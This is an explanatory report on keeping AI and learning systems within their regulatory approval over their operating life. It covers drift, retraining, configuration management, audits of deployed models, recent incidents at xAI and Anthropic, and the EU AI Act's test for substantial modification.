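# Keeping learning systems within their approval: re-qualification, configuration management and regulation over the operating life

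## Why approval at launch does not last for a learning system

A learning system is one whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from training on data, whether or not it keeps learning in use. Examples include software that reads medical scans, the vision system of a self-driving car and a chatbot. In medicine, aviation and some other fields, many such systems need approval from a regulator or certifier before use. The approver bases the decision on test results, an analysis of what could go wrong, and a description of who will use the system and where. This evidence applies to one version of the system in one set of conditions, and both can change after approval. Through-life assurance is the work of keeping the evidence and the argument for a system's safety valid from first use to retirement.

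Older branches of engineering have the same problem. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, drew on railways, reactors and defence software, where engineers typically make the safety case before the system starts operating. That case relies on predictions about the equipment and its operators, and Kelly and McDermid thought it would almost inevitably need revision, even if the design stayed the same. Learning systems add to the problem because they are updated frequently and depend on data that may stop resembling the world. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, judge that for machines such as self-driving vehicles and drones, certifying a snapshot taken before deployment is "poorly matched to the lifecycle of these systems".

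### What an approval covers

A hypothetical hospital tool reads 200 chest X-rays a day for signs of one disease, which 1% of the patients have. That makes two patients with the disease a day on average, or about 730 a year. The approved version finds 90% of them, so it misses about 73 a year.

The 90% describes the tool as the maker tested it, with particular weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets), a particular threshold for raising a flag, images from a particular scanner and a particular mix of patients. Together these define the assured envelope, which is the set of purposes, operating conditions, performance limits and system versions for which evidence of acceptable safety exists. If the maker tested only on adults, a child's X-ray falls outside the envelope, because nobody has shown whether the tool works on children.

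An approval needs a record of the versions it covers. Engineers call this record the baseline and judge every later change against it. A product name isn't enough, because two hospitals can buy the same product and run different models. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's (IMDRF) draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) describes some sites that choose settings from a range the manufacturer has already validated, and others where the model itself is retrained on local data.

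An assurance case connects the evidence to the approval decision through a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. Under the definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the argument must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". The application and environment are therefore part of the claim, and when either changes, the old argument no longer covers how the system is used. Likewise, *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) explains that certification claims in aviation hold only inside a declared operational design domain, the conditions in which the system may operate.

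### Three kinds of learning system

How an approval goes out of date depends partly on when the system's weights can change. Some systems are frozen for life, meaning the maker trains the model once and never replaces it. Others are frozen between releases. Their weights stay fixed in use, but the maker occasionally trains and releases a new version. In a system with online learning, the weights change during operation, without a separate release.

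Regulators and standards bodies make similar distinctions. The IMDRF draft separates models with no planned updates, models with discrete updates and models that update themselves. ISO/TS 24971-2, ISO's risk guidance for medical devices, allows for both periodic retraining and continuous learning from patient data. The 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned AI", which is static in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps adapting, and discusses frequent offline updates as a special case of learned AI.

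This distinction determines what an approver can examine. With a frozen model, the approver can examine the same weights that will run in service. With periodic releases, the FAA would put every new version through safety assurance, so the time this takes limits how often a maker can update. A company that can retrain every week, but needs three months to assure each version before starting on the next, can release four versions a year. Online learning leaves no stable version to examine, so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself, which the FAA still regards as a research topic.

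The X-ray tool's weights are frozen between releases, but its threshold, the software that prepares the images and any outside service the tool uses can still change. One risk listed in the IMDRF draft is that a device may perform worse when another company changes a general-purpose model it depends on.

### Three ways an approval lapses

A certificate of approval stays in force until it expires or an authority withdraws it, but the reasons for believing what it certifies may stop applying long before then.

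A change to the system is the easiest cause to recognise. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists model updates, retraining, data refreshes, new tools and changes to scaffolding (the ordinary software around a model). Any of these may alter the risks and so invalidate earlier evidence. Sometimes the change is trivial and the evidence still holds, but until someone establishes that, the approval applies only to the previous version of the system.

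The surroundings can also change while the system stays exactly as approved. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner. Its images may be sharper, darker, or different in ways no radiologist would notice, but the 90% was measured on images from the old scanner. Engineers call this drift, meaning a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, that can make a model less accurate.

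*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in breast screening. The study ran one commercial AI product on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that had used three makes of machine. The product scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the study flagged every mammogram that scored 23 or more. This threshold caught 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens machines but 65.7% on Philips machines, whose images tended to score lower (a median of 3, against 10 for Siemens). According to an executive of the company that makes the product, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the gap, though the company has published no details of the training data. Lowering the threshold to 16 for Philips images raised the figure to 77.1%, still well below the other two makes.

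The Philips group included only 35 cancers, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 81%. The researchers also simulated an AI that decides alone, which they say neither law nor ethics would permit in practice. Even so, the gap is large enough to be worrying. A similar loss on the new chest scanner would leave the invented tool finding about 13 patients in every 20 instead of 18, even though none of its weights had changed.

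A large study before launch does not rule out surprises either. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services of Britain's National Health Service, then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The live data differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed recalibration. A new threshold changes the system, so a lapse in approval caused by different data easily leads to one caused by a changed system.

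People are part of a system's surroundings too, and their behaviour can change. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in a train cab. The safety argument assumes that drivers heed the buzzer, but if it sounds more often than necessary, they may learn to cancel it by reflex. The assumption would then be false even though the equipment had not changed. Radiologists might similarly come to rely too much on the X-ray tool, and the IMDRF draft warns that such over-reliance can take time to develop and can go unnoticed in testing or early use.

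New evidence can undo an approval even when neither the system nor its surroundings have changed. Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, an argument is valid only if evidence supports every claim and the evidence is itself sound (Kelly, 2026, *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*). If the X-ray tool's maker discovers that some of its test patients were also in the training data, then the 90% figure was too high from the start and the approval rested on a mistake. Experience in service can have the same effect, for instance when a part fails more often than the engineers had estimated. An accident may also change the requirements for a whole class of product. After a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air airliner, regulators added a rule on inadvertent deployment, as Kelly and McDermid recount, which earlier safety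 arguments had not been required to address.

### Why retraining is not like a software patch

In the example, the maker responds to the new scanner by adding images from it to the training data and retraining the model. This looks like routine maintenance. When a programmer fixes a fault in conventional software, colleagues can read the changed lines, trace which other parts of the program use them and work out which inputs could now give a different result. They sometimes get this wrong, which is one reason they rerun old tests after a fix, but the code gives them a place to start.

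A retrained neural network gives them much less. Write the tool's score for an image *x* as *f*(*x*, *w*), where *w* stands for all the weights together. Training searches for the *w* that makes the average error over the training images as small as it can. Add images from the new scanner and that average changes, so the search ends at different weights, *w* + Δ*w*. For a small shift, the score of any given image then changes by approximately

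∇*f*(*x*, *w*) · Δ*w*

where ∇*f* measures how sensitive that image's score is to each weight. In words: multiply each weight's movement by the image's sensitivity to it, and add up the results. Nothing in the formula depends on which scanner took the image. An X-ray from the old scanner goes through the same weights, so its score will generally move too, though the maker touched none of the old data.

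Most of these changes in score may be tiny, but even a tiny change matters if it crosses the threshold. If the tool flags scores of 0.50 and above, a patient whose score drops from 0.51 to 0.49 is now missed, while another who was missed before may now be found. The retrained version could therefore still find 18 of 20 patients but miss a different two. Two training runs on identical data can also produce different models, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the images in random order.

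Reading the weights does not reveal much about what an update will do. The FAA explains that in a conventional design, engineers derive the detailed requirements from higher-level ones and can trace each back to its source. Training breaks this link, because a large network may have thousands of weights doing simple arithmetic, and no one can trace them to a requirement such as "find small lesions near the heart". Comparing the old and new files will show that nearly every weight has changed, but very little about which patients the changes affect. The maker also cannot assume that the updated system will keep the old one's good behaviour. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how an environment will respond to a machine's actions, concludes that existing studies do not show that an updated component preserves every property of the one it replaced.

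The maker could limit the effects of retraining by keeping the approved model for the old scanner and sending only the new scanner's images to the retrained one. Readings from the old scanner would then stay unchanged, and the only remaining questions would be whether the routing works and whether the retrained model is good enough for the new scanner's images. The guarantee that the old readings stay unchanged would come from ordinary software around the models, which engineers can read.

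### How the controls depend on one another

Re-qualifying a changed system means showing again, by test and argument, that it meets its requirements. Re-approval, or re-certification, is a formal decision by a regulator or certifier that people may use the changed system. A maker may need to re-qualify a system after a change that doesn't require re-approval, and each regime has its own test for which changes do.

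Neither task works without configuration management, which means identifying every part whose change could alter behaviour, controlling changes to those parts, recording their status and auditing the result. Suppose the X-ray tool starts missing more patients a month after the scanner arrives. If the hospital has no record of when the retrained model went live or which threshold came with it, staff cannot tell whether the scanner, the model or the setting is to blame. A re-test is also useless if nobody knows which version it tested. Monitoring depends on the re-test, because a detection rate of 84% in service means little without an expected rate to compare it with. Monitoring results may then prompt another retraining, which starts the sequence again. Regulation affects the whole process because it determines who must keep the records, which changes need permission and who must be told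 about a failure.

Researchers have begun to build this loop into the assurance case itself. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose attaching monitors to individual claims. If confidence in a claim drops below a set level, such as 0.95, the claim reopens. After an update, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, gather new evidence for the uncertain ones and reset the monitors to match. So far the team has worked out only the design stage, using an illustrative robot that inspects a nuclear store. *Towards Safe World Models* uses the term "assurance renewal" for deciding whether a changed system can inherit an earlier safety claim, and finds little direct evidence that anyone can yet automate this decision for models that update continuously.

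Practice lags further behind. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* reports that the six aviation and AI specialists interviewed pointed to an absence of oversight after deployment. Six people are a small sample, but the duty to oversee systems in service is an old one. The UK Ministry of Defence already tells its project teams to maintain the safety case throughout service as the design, operation or conditions change.

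Part of the difficulty is that no single party has all the relevant information. In medicine, the law makes the manufacturer responsible for monitoring a device after sale, but the IMDRF draft acknowledges that manufacturers may depend on hospitals to collect much of the data. In the example, the hospital knows when its new scanner goes into use, while the manufacturer knows what went into the retrained model. Unless they tell each other, the hospital may run the old model on the new scanner for weeks, and the first sign of trouble could be a patient whose disease the tool missed.

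## Controlling the configuration of a learning system

To find out why the X-ray tool has started missing patients, the hospital and the manufacturer need to know exactly what was running on a given day. Aerospace engineers developed configuration management to solve the same problem in aircraft and spacecraft, whose thousands of parts kept changing. In the ISO 10007 guidelines (ISO, 2017), the work starts with a plan and then has four parts. Identification means choosing which parts to control, giving each version a unique name and recording the approved set as a baseline. Change control means that someone with authority decides on each proposed change before it takes effect. Status accounting means keeping a running record of versions, proposed changes and changes made. An audit checks the real system against that record.

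NASA's *Configuration Management*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, follows the same scheme, which it takes from the industry standard EIA-649. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), finds that configuration control can work for AI much as it does for conventional software. However, many more things can alter a learning system's behaviour, and engineers are much less able to predict what each change will do.

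### Which parts to control

ISO defines a configuration item as something within the product that serves an end use. That is too narrow for a learning system, because a training image helps determine its weights but has no function in the installed product. ONR's rule is better. It requires control of any element that may affect the behaviour of the final system, and a learning system has many such elements.

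| Configuration item | Why a change to it matters |
|---|---|
| Training data and labels | Training fits the weights to them, so a corrected label can shift every weight a little |
| Test data and labels | They leave behaviour alone but alter the measured performance |
| Training code, settings and libraries | They govern how training searches for the weights |
| Random seed and order of the data | The seed starts the random numbers that training draws on; a new seed or order leads to different weights |
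| Weights | They determine the model's output for each input |
| Thresholds and other settings | They turn scores into decisions |
| Prompts | These standing instructions steer a language model's answers |
| Retrieval sources | The system looks up documents in them and adds the text to its input |
| Tools | These are outside programs the model can call, and a new one gives it new ways to act |
| Serving software | It prepares inputs, runs the model and passes on the results |
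| Hardware | Different chips round numbers differently and add them in a different order |

Configuration control includes the order of the training data. Training adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, so earlier batches affect later adjustments. ONR warns that reordering the data alone can significantly change the resulting model.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, covers configuration management in a single objective of its concept paper on machine learning. An applicant should apply "all configuration management principles" to the data produced in developing a model. EASA names versioning, baselines, change control, reproducibility, problem reporting and archiving among these principles. It expects the configuration items to include the collected data; the training, validation and test sets behind the frozen model; and the tools that transformed the data.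 The tools matter because a script that crops or brightens images before training can change a model as much as new images can.

This is still guidance, with no legal force. EASA published the version described here, Issue 02, in March 2024. EASA (2026) opened a proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. It adds techniques such as reinforcement learning, and operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

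### Versions, hashes and bills of materials

Someone can replace a file without changing its version number. A cryptographic hash reveals such a change by turning a file of any size into a short string, 64 characters long in the common SHA-256 method. If one bit of the file changes, the string is completely different, and the chance that two different files share a string is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. The hospital can therefore hash the weights on its own server and compare the result with the string in the approval record. A digital signature on the hash proves who approved the file. Vehicle regulators use a related tool, a software identification number that links a car's software to its approval.

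A dataset needs one more step. The maker hashes each image together with its label, writes the results in a list and then hashes the list:

*D* = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂, …, *hₙ*), where *hᵢ* = *H*(image *i*, label *i*)

The single string *D* changes if anyone adds or removes an image, corrects a label or reorders the list. The list also helps detect the mistake described earlier, in which test patients turn up in the training data, because any *hᵢ* that appears in both the training and test lists indicates a copied image. This check will not detect two different X-rays of the same patient, so the maker also needs to include a patient identifier in the record.

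A hash identifies a file without preserving it. If the maker deletes the training images and keeps only *D*, it cannot retrain the model, so EASA also asks for archiving, retrieval and a retention period. Even a complete archive may not reproduce the weights exactly, because chips that work in parallel can add the same numbers in a different order on each run. The safest course is to archive the weights along with everything used to produce them.

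Data lineage is the record of where each item came from and what anyone did to it afterwards. Suppose a hospital that supplied training images discovers that one of its radiologists mislabelled several hundred of them. With lineage, the maker can look up which datasets contain those images and which released models it trained on them, rather than having to treat every model as suspect.

A bill of materials puts this information into a parts list that can be supplied with the product. Software companies already provide them so that a customer who hears of a flaw in a library can check which products contain it. A bill of materials for a model adds the base model the maker started from, the datasets and the training software. One for a dataset covers its sources, collection dates, labelling and processing. The two main software formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets.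 A maker that rents a model from another company will have gaps in its list, because it doesn't have the weights and must identify the model by the supplier's version name.

Many tools exist for this work. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, consider dataset versioning, experiment tracking and model registries crucial for traceability in certification. There is less evidence about how well such tools perform in daily use. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, audit and record-keeping for deployed models. Many of the studies proposed a design or a prototype, and fewer tested one in realistic operation. Some of the designs also automatically block any update whose origin they cannot verify.

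### Why identical weights can behave differently

Matching hashes prove that two sites have the same weights, but they may still get different results. Engineers usually convert a model after training and before use. They remove the parts used only in training, change the file format and often simplify the arithmetic so that the model runs faster. EASA asks applicants to identify every such step and the tools involved, and to confirm that the model behaves as before within a stated tolerance. If a step alters behaviour or performance, the model has to go back through the checks on training.

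The hardware matters because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Many AI chips use a 16-bit format called bf16, which has no value between about 0.498 and 0.5. If the X-ray tool gives a patient a score of 0.4995, a 32-bit format keeps the score below the threshold of 0.50 and the tool raises no flag. In bf16 the score rounds to 0.5, and the tool flags the patient. The order of addition also affects the result. The next number after 256 in bf16 is 258, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. A chip that adds 1 to 256 twice gets 256, while one that adds the two 1s together first gets 258. A neural network does millions of additions for each image, and different chips and software libraries arrange them differently.

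Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ran into a fault of this kind in 2025. It serves Claude on three families of chips, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and aims for the same quality on each. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), then picks one of the most likely. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that on Google's chips the model calculated these probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some of the operations to 32 bits. Operations that should have identified the same token as most likely then disagreed, and sometimes that token dropped out of consideration.

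In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a fault. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to remove what they believed was the cause and deleted the workaround, which had been hiding a second fault. This second fault was in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, so comparing model weights would not have found it. The method occasionally gave completely wrong results, but only with certain models and batch sizes, and the fault could appear or disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools.

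EASA asks applicants to list the differences between the computer used to train the model and the one used to verify it, and to assess the possible effects of each difference. Applicants can skip this if they carry out the complete verification on the target platform, which is usually the better option. EASA also warns that graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, have features that existing aviation hardware guidance does not cover.

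### A baseline record for the X-ray tool

A short baseline for the invented tool might look like this. Each code stands for a full hash, and the last two columns show the record after the scanner arrives and then after the retraining.

| Entry | Approved baseline | New scanner arrives | Maker retrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | W1 | W1 | W2 |
| Training images and labels | T1 (old scanner) | T1 | T2 (T1 plus new-scanner images) |
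| Test images and labels | E1 (old scanner) | E1 | E2 (E1 plus new-scanner images) |
| Random seed | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Training code and libraries | C1 | C1 | C1 |
| Image preparation software | P1 | P1 | P1 |
| Threshold | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50, needs checking |
| Serving software and chip | R1 | R1 | R1 |
| Scanner | Old model | New model | New model |
| Patients | Adults | Adults | Adults |
| Detection rate | 90% on E1 | Unknown for new scanner | Unknown until re-test on E2 |

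The scanner's arrival changes one equipment entry in the baseline, but it means the evidence for the tool's detection rate no longer applies. A baseline that covered only the manufacturer's product would miss this change, because everything the manufacturer controls stays the same.

Retraining replaces the weights and both lists of images. Some entries that look unchanged also need attention. The seed is still 17, but it now shuffles a longer list, so training uses the old images in a new order. The threshold is still 0.50, but a score of 0.50 from the new weights, W2, may not mean what it meant from W1.

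Keeping these rows up to date requires both the hospital and the manufacturer. SAE International's *Configuration Management Standard* (2019), the current edition of EIA-649, allows for this, since the organisations that upgrade and service a product take over configuration management once it is in operation. The hospital and the manufacturer need to agree in writing who updates which row and how quickly they tell each other about changes. If a second hospital keeps its old scanner and the old weights, the manufacturer must maintain two baselines, and a fault report from either hospital is of little use until someone establishes which baseline it concerns.

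### Who may change what is running

ISO uses the term "dispositioning authority" for the person or group that decides on a change. Before approving a change, the authority should verify that it is necessary, that its consequences are acceptable, that it has been documented and categorised, and that the plan for carrying it out is satisfactory. At NASA, the decision is made by a board whose members can commit the teams they represent. The board must then make sure that engineers carry out the change as approved.

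Most organisations apply this sort of discipline to code but have been slower to apply it to prompts, which anyone can edit in plain English and which take effect immediately. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, altered the system prompt of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. A system prompt contains standing instructions that a model receives before each user's message. Grok began answering unrelated questions, including one about business software, with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI later reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

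xAI did have a review process for prompt changes, and by its own account someone got around it. The process was therefore a rule that staff could break, and nothing in the serving system stopped an unreviewed prompt from going live. Nor was it the first time. In February 2025, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls, Grok had briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change. Whatever xAI did after February did not prevent a repeat three months later.

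The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, run a monitoring team around the clock, and add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It never explained who made the May change or how they got past the review, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new checks would have stopped it. A stronger control would have the serving software load only prompts that a second person has digitally signed. An employee bypassing the review would then also have to defeat the signature check, which would be much harder to pass off as routine work.

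### Keeping the record and checking it

If the X-ray tool missed 21 patients in a month instead of the expected 6, status accounting would let staff compare the dates of those cases with the dates of every recent change. This requires the tool to store a version code with each result and the hospital to log the day the scanner went into use.

Anthropic had this problem in 2025, when two other faults occurred at the same time as the compiler fault. On 5 August its system began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, misdirected more of them, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had at least one message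 sent to the wrong type of server. Meanwhile, a faulty setting on the Google chips made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic admits that it did not immediately connect the two. The engineers had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes, and the reports looked random because three faults were producing different symptoms on different platforms. Their tests were too noisy to distinguish a working system from a broken one, and also missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. These changes were authorised, unlike the one at xAI, so stricter approval alone would not have helped. Version control did help with recovery, because engineers could restore the earlier code once they suspected a change. They did so even for Sonnet 4, where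 they never reproduced the compiler fault.

Even an accurate log shows only what people believe is running, and an audit checks whether they are right. *SWE-084*, NASA's guidance on software audits, distinguishes two types. A physical audit checks that every part in the baseline is present in the right version, and a functional audit uses test results to check that the product meets its requirements. Both examine samples because nobody can inspect every record. The auditors should not be directly responsible for the software they examine.

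For the X-ray tool, the physical audit would involve computing the hashes on the hospital's server and comparing them with the baseline. As part of the functional audit, the hospital could run a fixed set of a few hundred X-rays through the installed tool and compare the scores with those the manufacturer recorded. A difference larger than the agreed tolerance would point to a problem in the serving software or the hardware, even if every hash matched. A language model is harder to check this way because its answers vary by design and a fault may appear only under certain loads. After its 2025 faults, Anthropic decided to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

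Grok's published prompts show what a simple physical audit can find. In July 2025 xAI blamed a passage in the system prompt for a run of antisemitic replies. The software developer Simon Willison found that the passage was missing from the prompt history xAI had been publishing since May. xAI was copying prompts into the public record by hand, and a record kept that way will eventually be wrong because someone will forget to update it. Willison recommended that xAI automate the step so that each new prompt would appear when it went live.

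Testing can also miss faults when the tested version differs from the one customers use. In March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code that was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for more than an hour. A bug caused the software to clear it on every later turn as well, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning and suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public build. The company took more than a week to find the cause, then decided that more of its staff should use the exact version customers get.

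### What the record cannot settle

Configuration control can establish what changed, when, and on whose authority, but not that the change was safe. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. This was an ordinary, deliberate change, and several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. Anthropic withdrew it four days after release because a broader set of tests had found a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models. The company knew which line it had added but had lacked a test that could detect the damage. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to that prompt.

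A baseline also contains only the conditions that someone thought to list, and the people who draw it up will sometimes guess wrong about which details affect a neural network. The breast-screening product, for example, caught fewer cancers on Philips machines. A hospital that recorded "mammography machine" without the make would have had a record that looked complete, and no warning of the problem.

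ONR therefore concludes that any change to the data, code or process behind a model is likely to require complete revalidation, because nobody can confine its effects to one part of the model. EASA is a little more lenient. An applicant who retrains a model under a newer version of the training software must meet the learning objectives again but can keep most of the evidence about the data. One who moves a finished model to a new chip must redo the implementation work but can keep most of the evidence about training. Both approaches make frequent updates laborious. ONR's study suggests that operators should decide how to handle updates before they build anything, because keeping the justification up to date may be feasible only for systems that will have very few changes.

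## Deciding whether a change needs a new approval

A maker that updates its product every month would struggle to keep repeating every test after every change. Change impact analysis identifies which requirements, hazards and evidence a change affects, so that the maker repeats only the work that the change has invalidated. It also helps to settle the separate legal question of whether the changed system needs a new approval.

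### How to analyse a change

The work starts with an exact description of the change, which should list every baseline entry that has changed or may now behave differently and explain why the maker changed it. For the retrained X-ray tool, "new model" is too vague a description.

Engineers then trace the change to the requirements it could affect, the hazards behind those requirements and the tests that support them. Suppose the tool must find 90% of patients with the disease, wrongly flag no more than 5% of healthy ones, and return a result within a minute. New weights could change both percentages on either scanner. They should not change the speed if the network keeps its size and runs on the same chip, so the old timing test is still valid. Since nobody can trace individual weights to particular requirements, the engineers have to assume that retraining affects every requirement about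 accuracy.

Whoever assesses a change should compare the changed system with the approved baseline, not just with the previous version. Suppose a tool is approved at 90% detection, and its maker releases four updates in a year, accepting any that loses less than two percentage points against the version before it. If each update loses 1.5 points, all four pass and the tool ends the year at 84%. At that rate it misses about 117 patients a year instead of 73. Comparing each update with the approved 90% would have stopped the second one, which brought the total loss to three points.

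The maker can now choose how to handle the change. For the X-ray tool, the choices might look like this:

| Change | What it could affect | Route |
|---|---|---|
| New colours on the results screen | Possibly how easily staff notice a flag | Record only, if staff can still see flags clearly |
| New chip in the hospital's server | Scores close to the threshold | Targeted re-test on a fixed set of X-rays |
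| Threshold lowered from 0.50 to 0.45 | Detection and false alarms | Targeted re-test of both rates; re-approval if 0.45 is outside the approved range |
| Model retrained on images from the new scanner | Every score | Full re-test; re-approval unless the original approval covers the retraining |
| Tool used on children | The purpose of the tool | Full re-test and re-approval |

Using the tool on children needs approval even though no files change, whereas a new chip may require days of testing but no approval.

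*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) divides changes to robots in a similar way. Minor changes may need only targeted regression tests, which check that what used to work still does. Changes to a robot's body, physical authority, exposure to hazards or core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the whole system. The changes worth analysing include recalibrated sensors, new users and newly discovered hazards, as well as new software.

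The survey also argues that a better average benchmark score is not reason enough to release an update. For example, if lowering the X-ray tool's threshold raised detection from 90% to 93%, the tool would find about 22 more patients a year. But if it also raised false alarms from 5% to 10%, radiologists would have to check about 20 wrongly flagged patients a day instead of 10, and they might start to dismiss the flags, as train drivers do with a buzzer that sounds too often.

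Finally, the maker records who chose the route, when, on what evidence, and why they thought the remaining tests unnecessary. Someone else should check a sample of the record-only decisions, because no later test could expose a mistake in them.

### The test in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes this judgement a legal one for "high-risk" systems. These include software that sorts job applications, as well as AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The Act distinguishes between the provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. For some systems, an independent organisation called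 a notified body must take part.

Under Article 3(23), a change is a "substantial modification" if it meets all of these conditions:

- It happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

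Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the current deployer is the only one that will use the modified system.

The word "affects" is open to dispute. A retrained model that is more accurate than the old one might count, since "affects" does not mean "worsens". Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is broader, covering any change that "may affect" compliance and giving a new operating system as an example. Under that wording, a new operating system on the X-ray tool's server would be enough to require a new assessment. But the article carries more legal weight, and its wording would let the maker test the tool on the new system and show that its compliance was unaffected.

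Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use, or to its performance, do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must also have assessed them at that time. Daniel Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2026) argues that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

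A frozen model that its provider retrains every few months does not obviously qualify for this rule, because it learns nothing between releases. The provider can still rely on the general definition, which excludes any change that it foresaw or planned. However, "foreseen" is much weaker than "pre-determined" or "assessed". A provider that writes "we may retrain the model each year" has foreseen the retraining without giving any reason to think the result will be safe. The Act would work better if it also required providers to describe the method, tests and limits for a planned change, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for the change plans it authorises for medical devices.

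Who applies the test depends on the product. Providers of recruitment systems assess their own products under Article 43(2), without a notified body, so they also decide whether a change is substantial, though a regulator may later disagree. If a notified body has assessed a system's technical documentation under Annex VII, as happens with some biometric systems, the provider must tell that body about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The X-ray tool's maker would follow the procedure in medical-device law, with the AI Act's requirements added to it.

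Certificates from notified bodies also expire. Article 44 limits them to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the other high-risk uses, and a provider can extend one only after a re-assessment. Even an unchanged system must therefore be reviewed to keep its certificate, which is useful when the conditions it operates in have changed. A recruitment system has no such certificate, so this deadline does not apply to it.

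### What the test takes from older product law

The idea of a substantial modification comes from EU rules on ordinary products, which the European Commission explains in its influential but non-binding Blue Guide. According to Schnurr, under the 2022 edition a modified product counts as new if its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way not foreseen in the initial risk assessment; the nature of the hazard has changed or the risk has increased; and someone supplies the product or puts it into service. The guide also treats software updates and repairs as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

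The AI Act's test is broader as written. A retrained model that is more accurate and creates no new hazard would not be a new product under the Blue Guide, because the risk has not increased. It could still be a new system under the AI Act, since Article 3(23) does not require an increase in risk. However, Recital 128 describes the Act's concept as being in line with the established one, so providers have a good argument for the narrower reading.

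The Blue Guide also limits the work of reassessment. A manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect, and must update the technical documentation only where the modification is relevant. A careful impact analysis is therefore useful even when the system turns out to need a new assessment, because it shows which of the old tests are still valid.

### Who becomes responsible

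A deployer that changes a system may take on the legal duties of the company that made it. Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes so. If the hospital retrained the X-ray model on its own patients' data, and this counted as a substantial modification, the hospital would take on the provider's duties, including a conformity assessment for a model whose original training data it may never have seen.

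The original company is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, specifies what this help includes. Where relevant, the original provider must supply adequate technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. It does not have these duties if it clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one.

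This arrangement works only if the two organisations know about each other. Schnurr finds that the Act does not directly require whoever modifies a system to tell the original provider. A company that sells access to a model over the internet may have thousands of customers and know little about how they use it.

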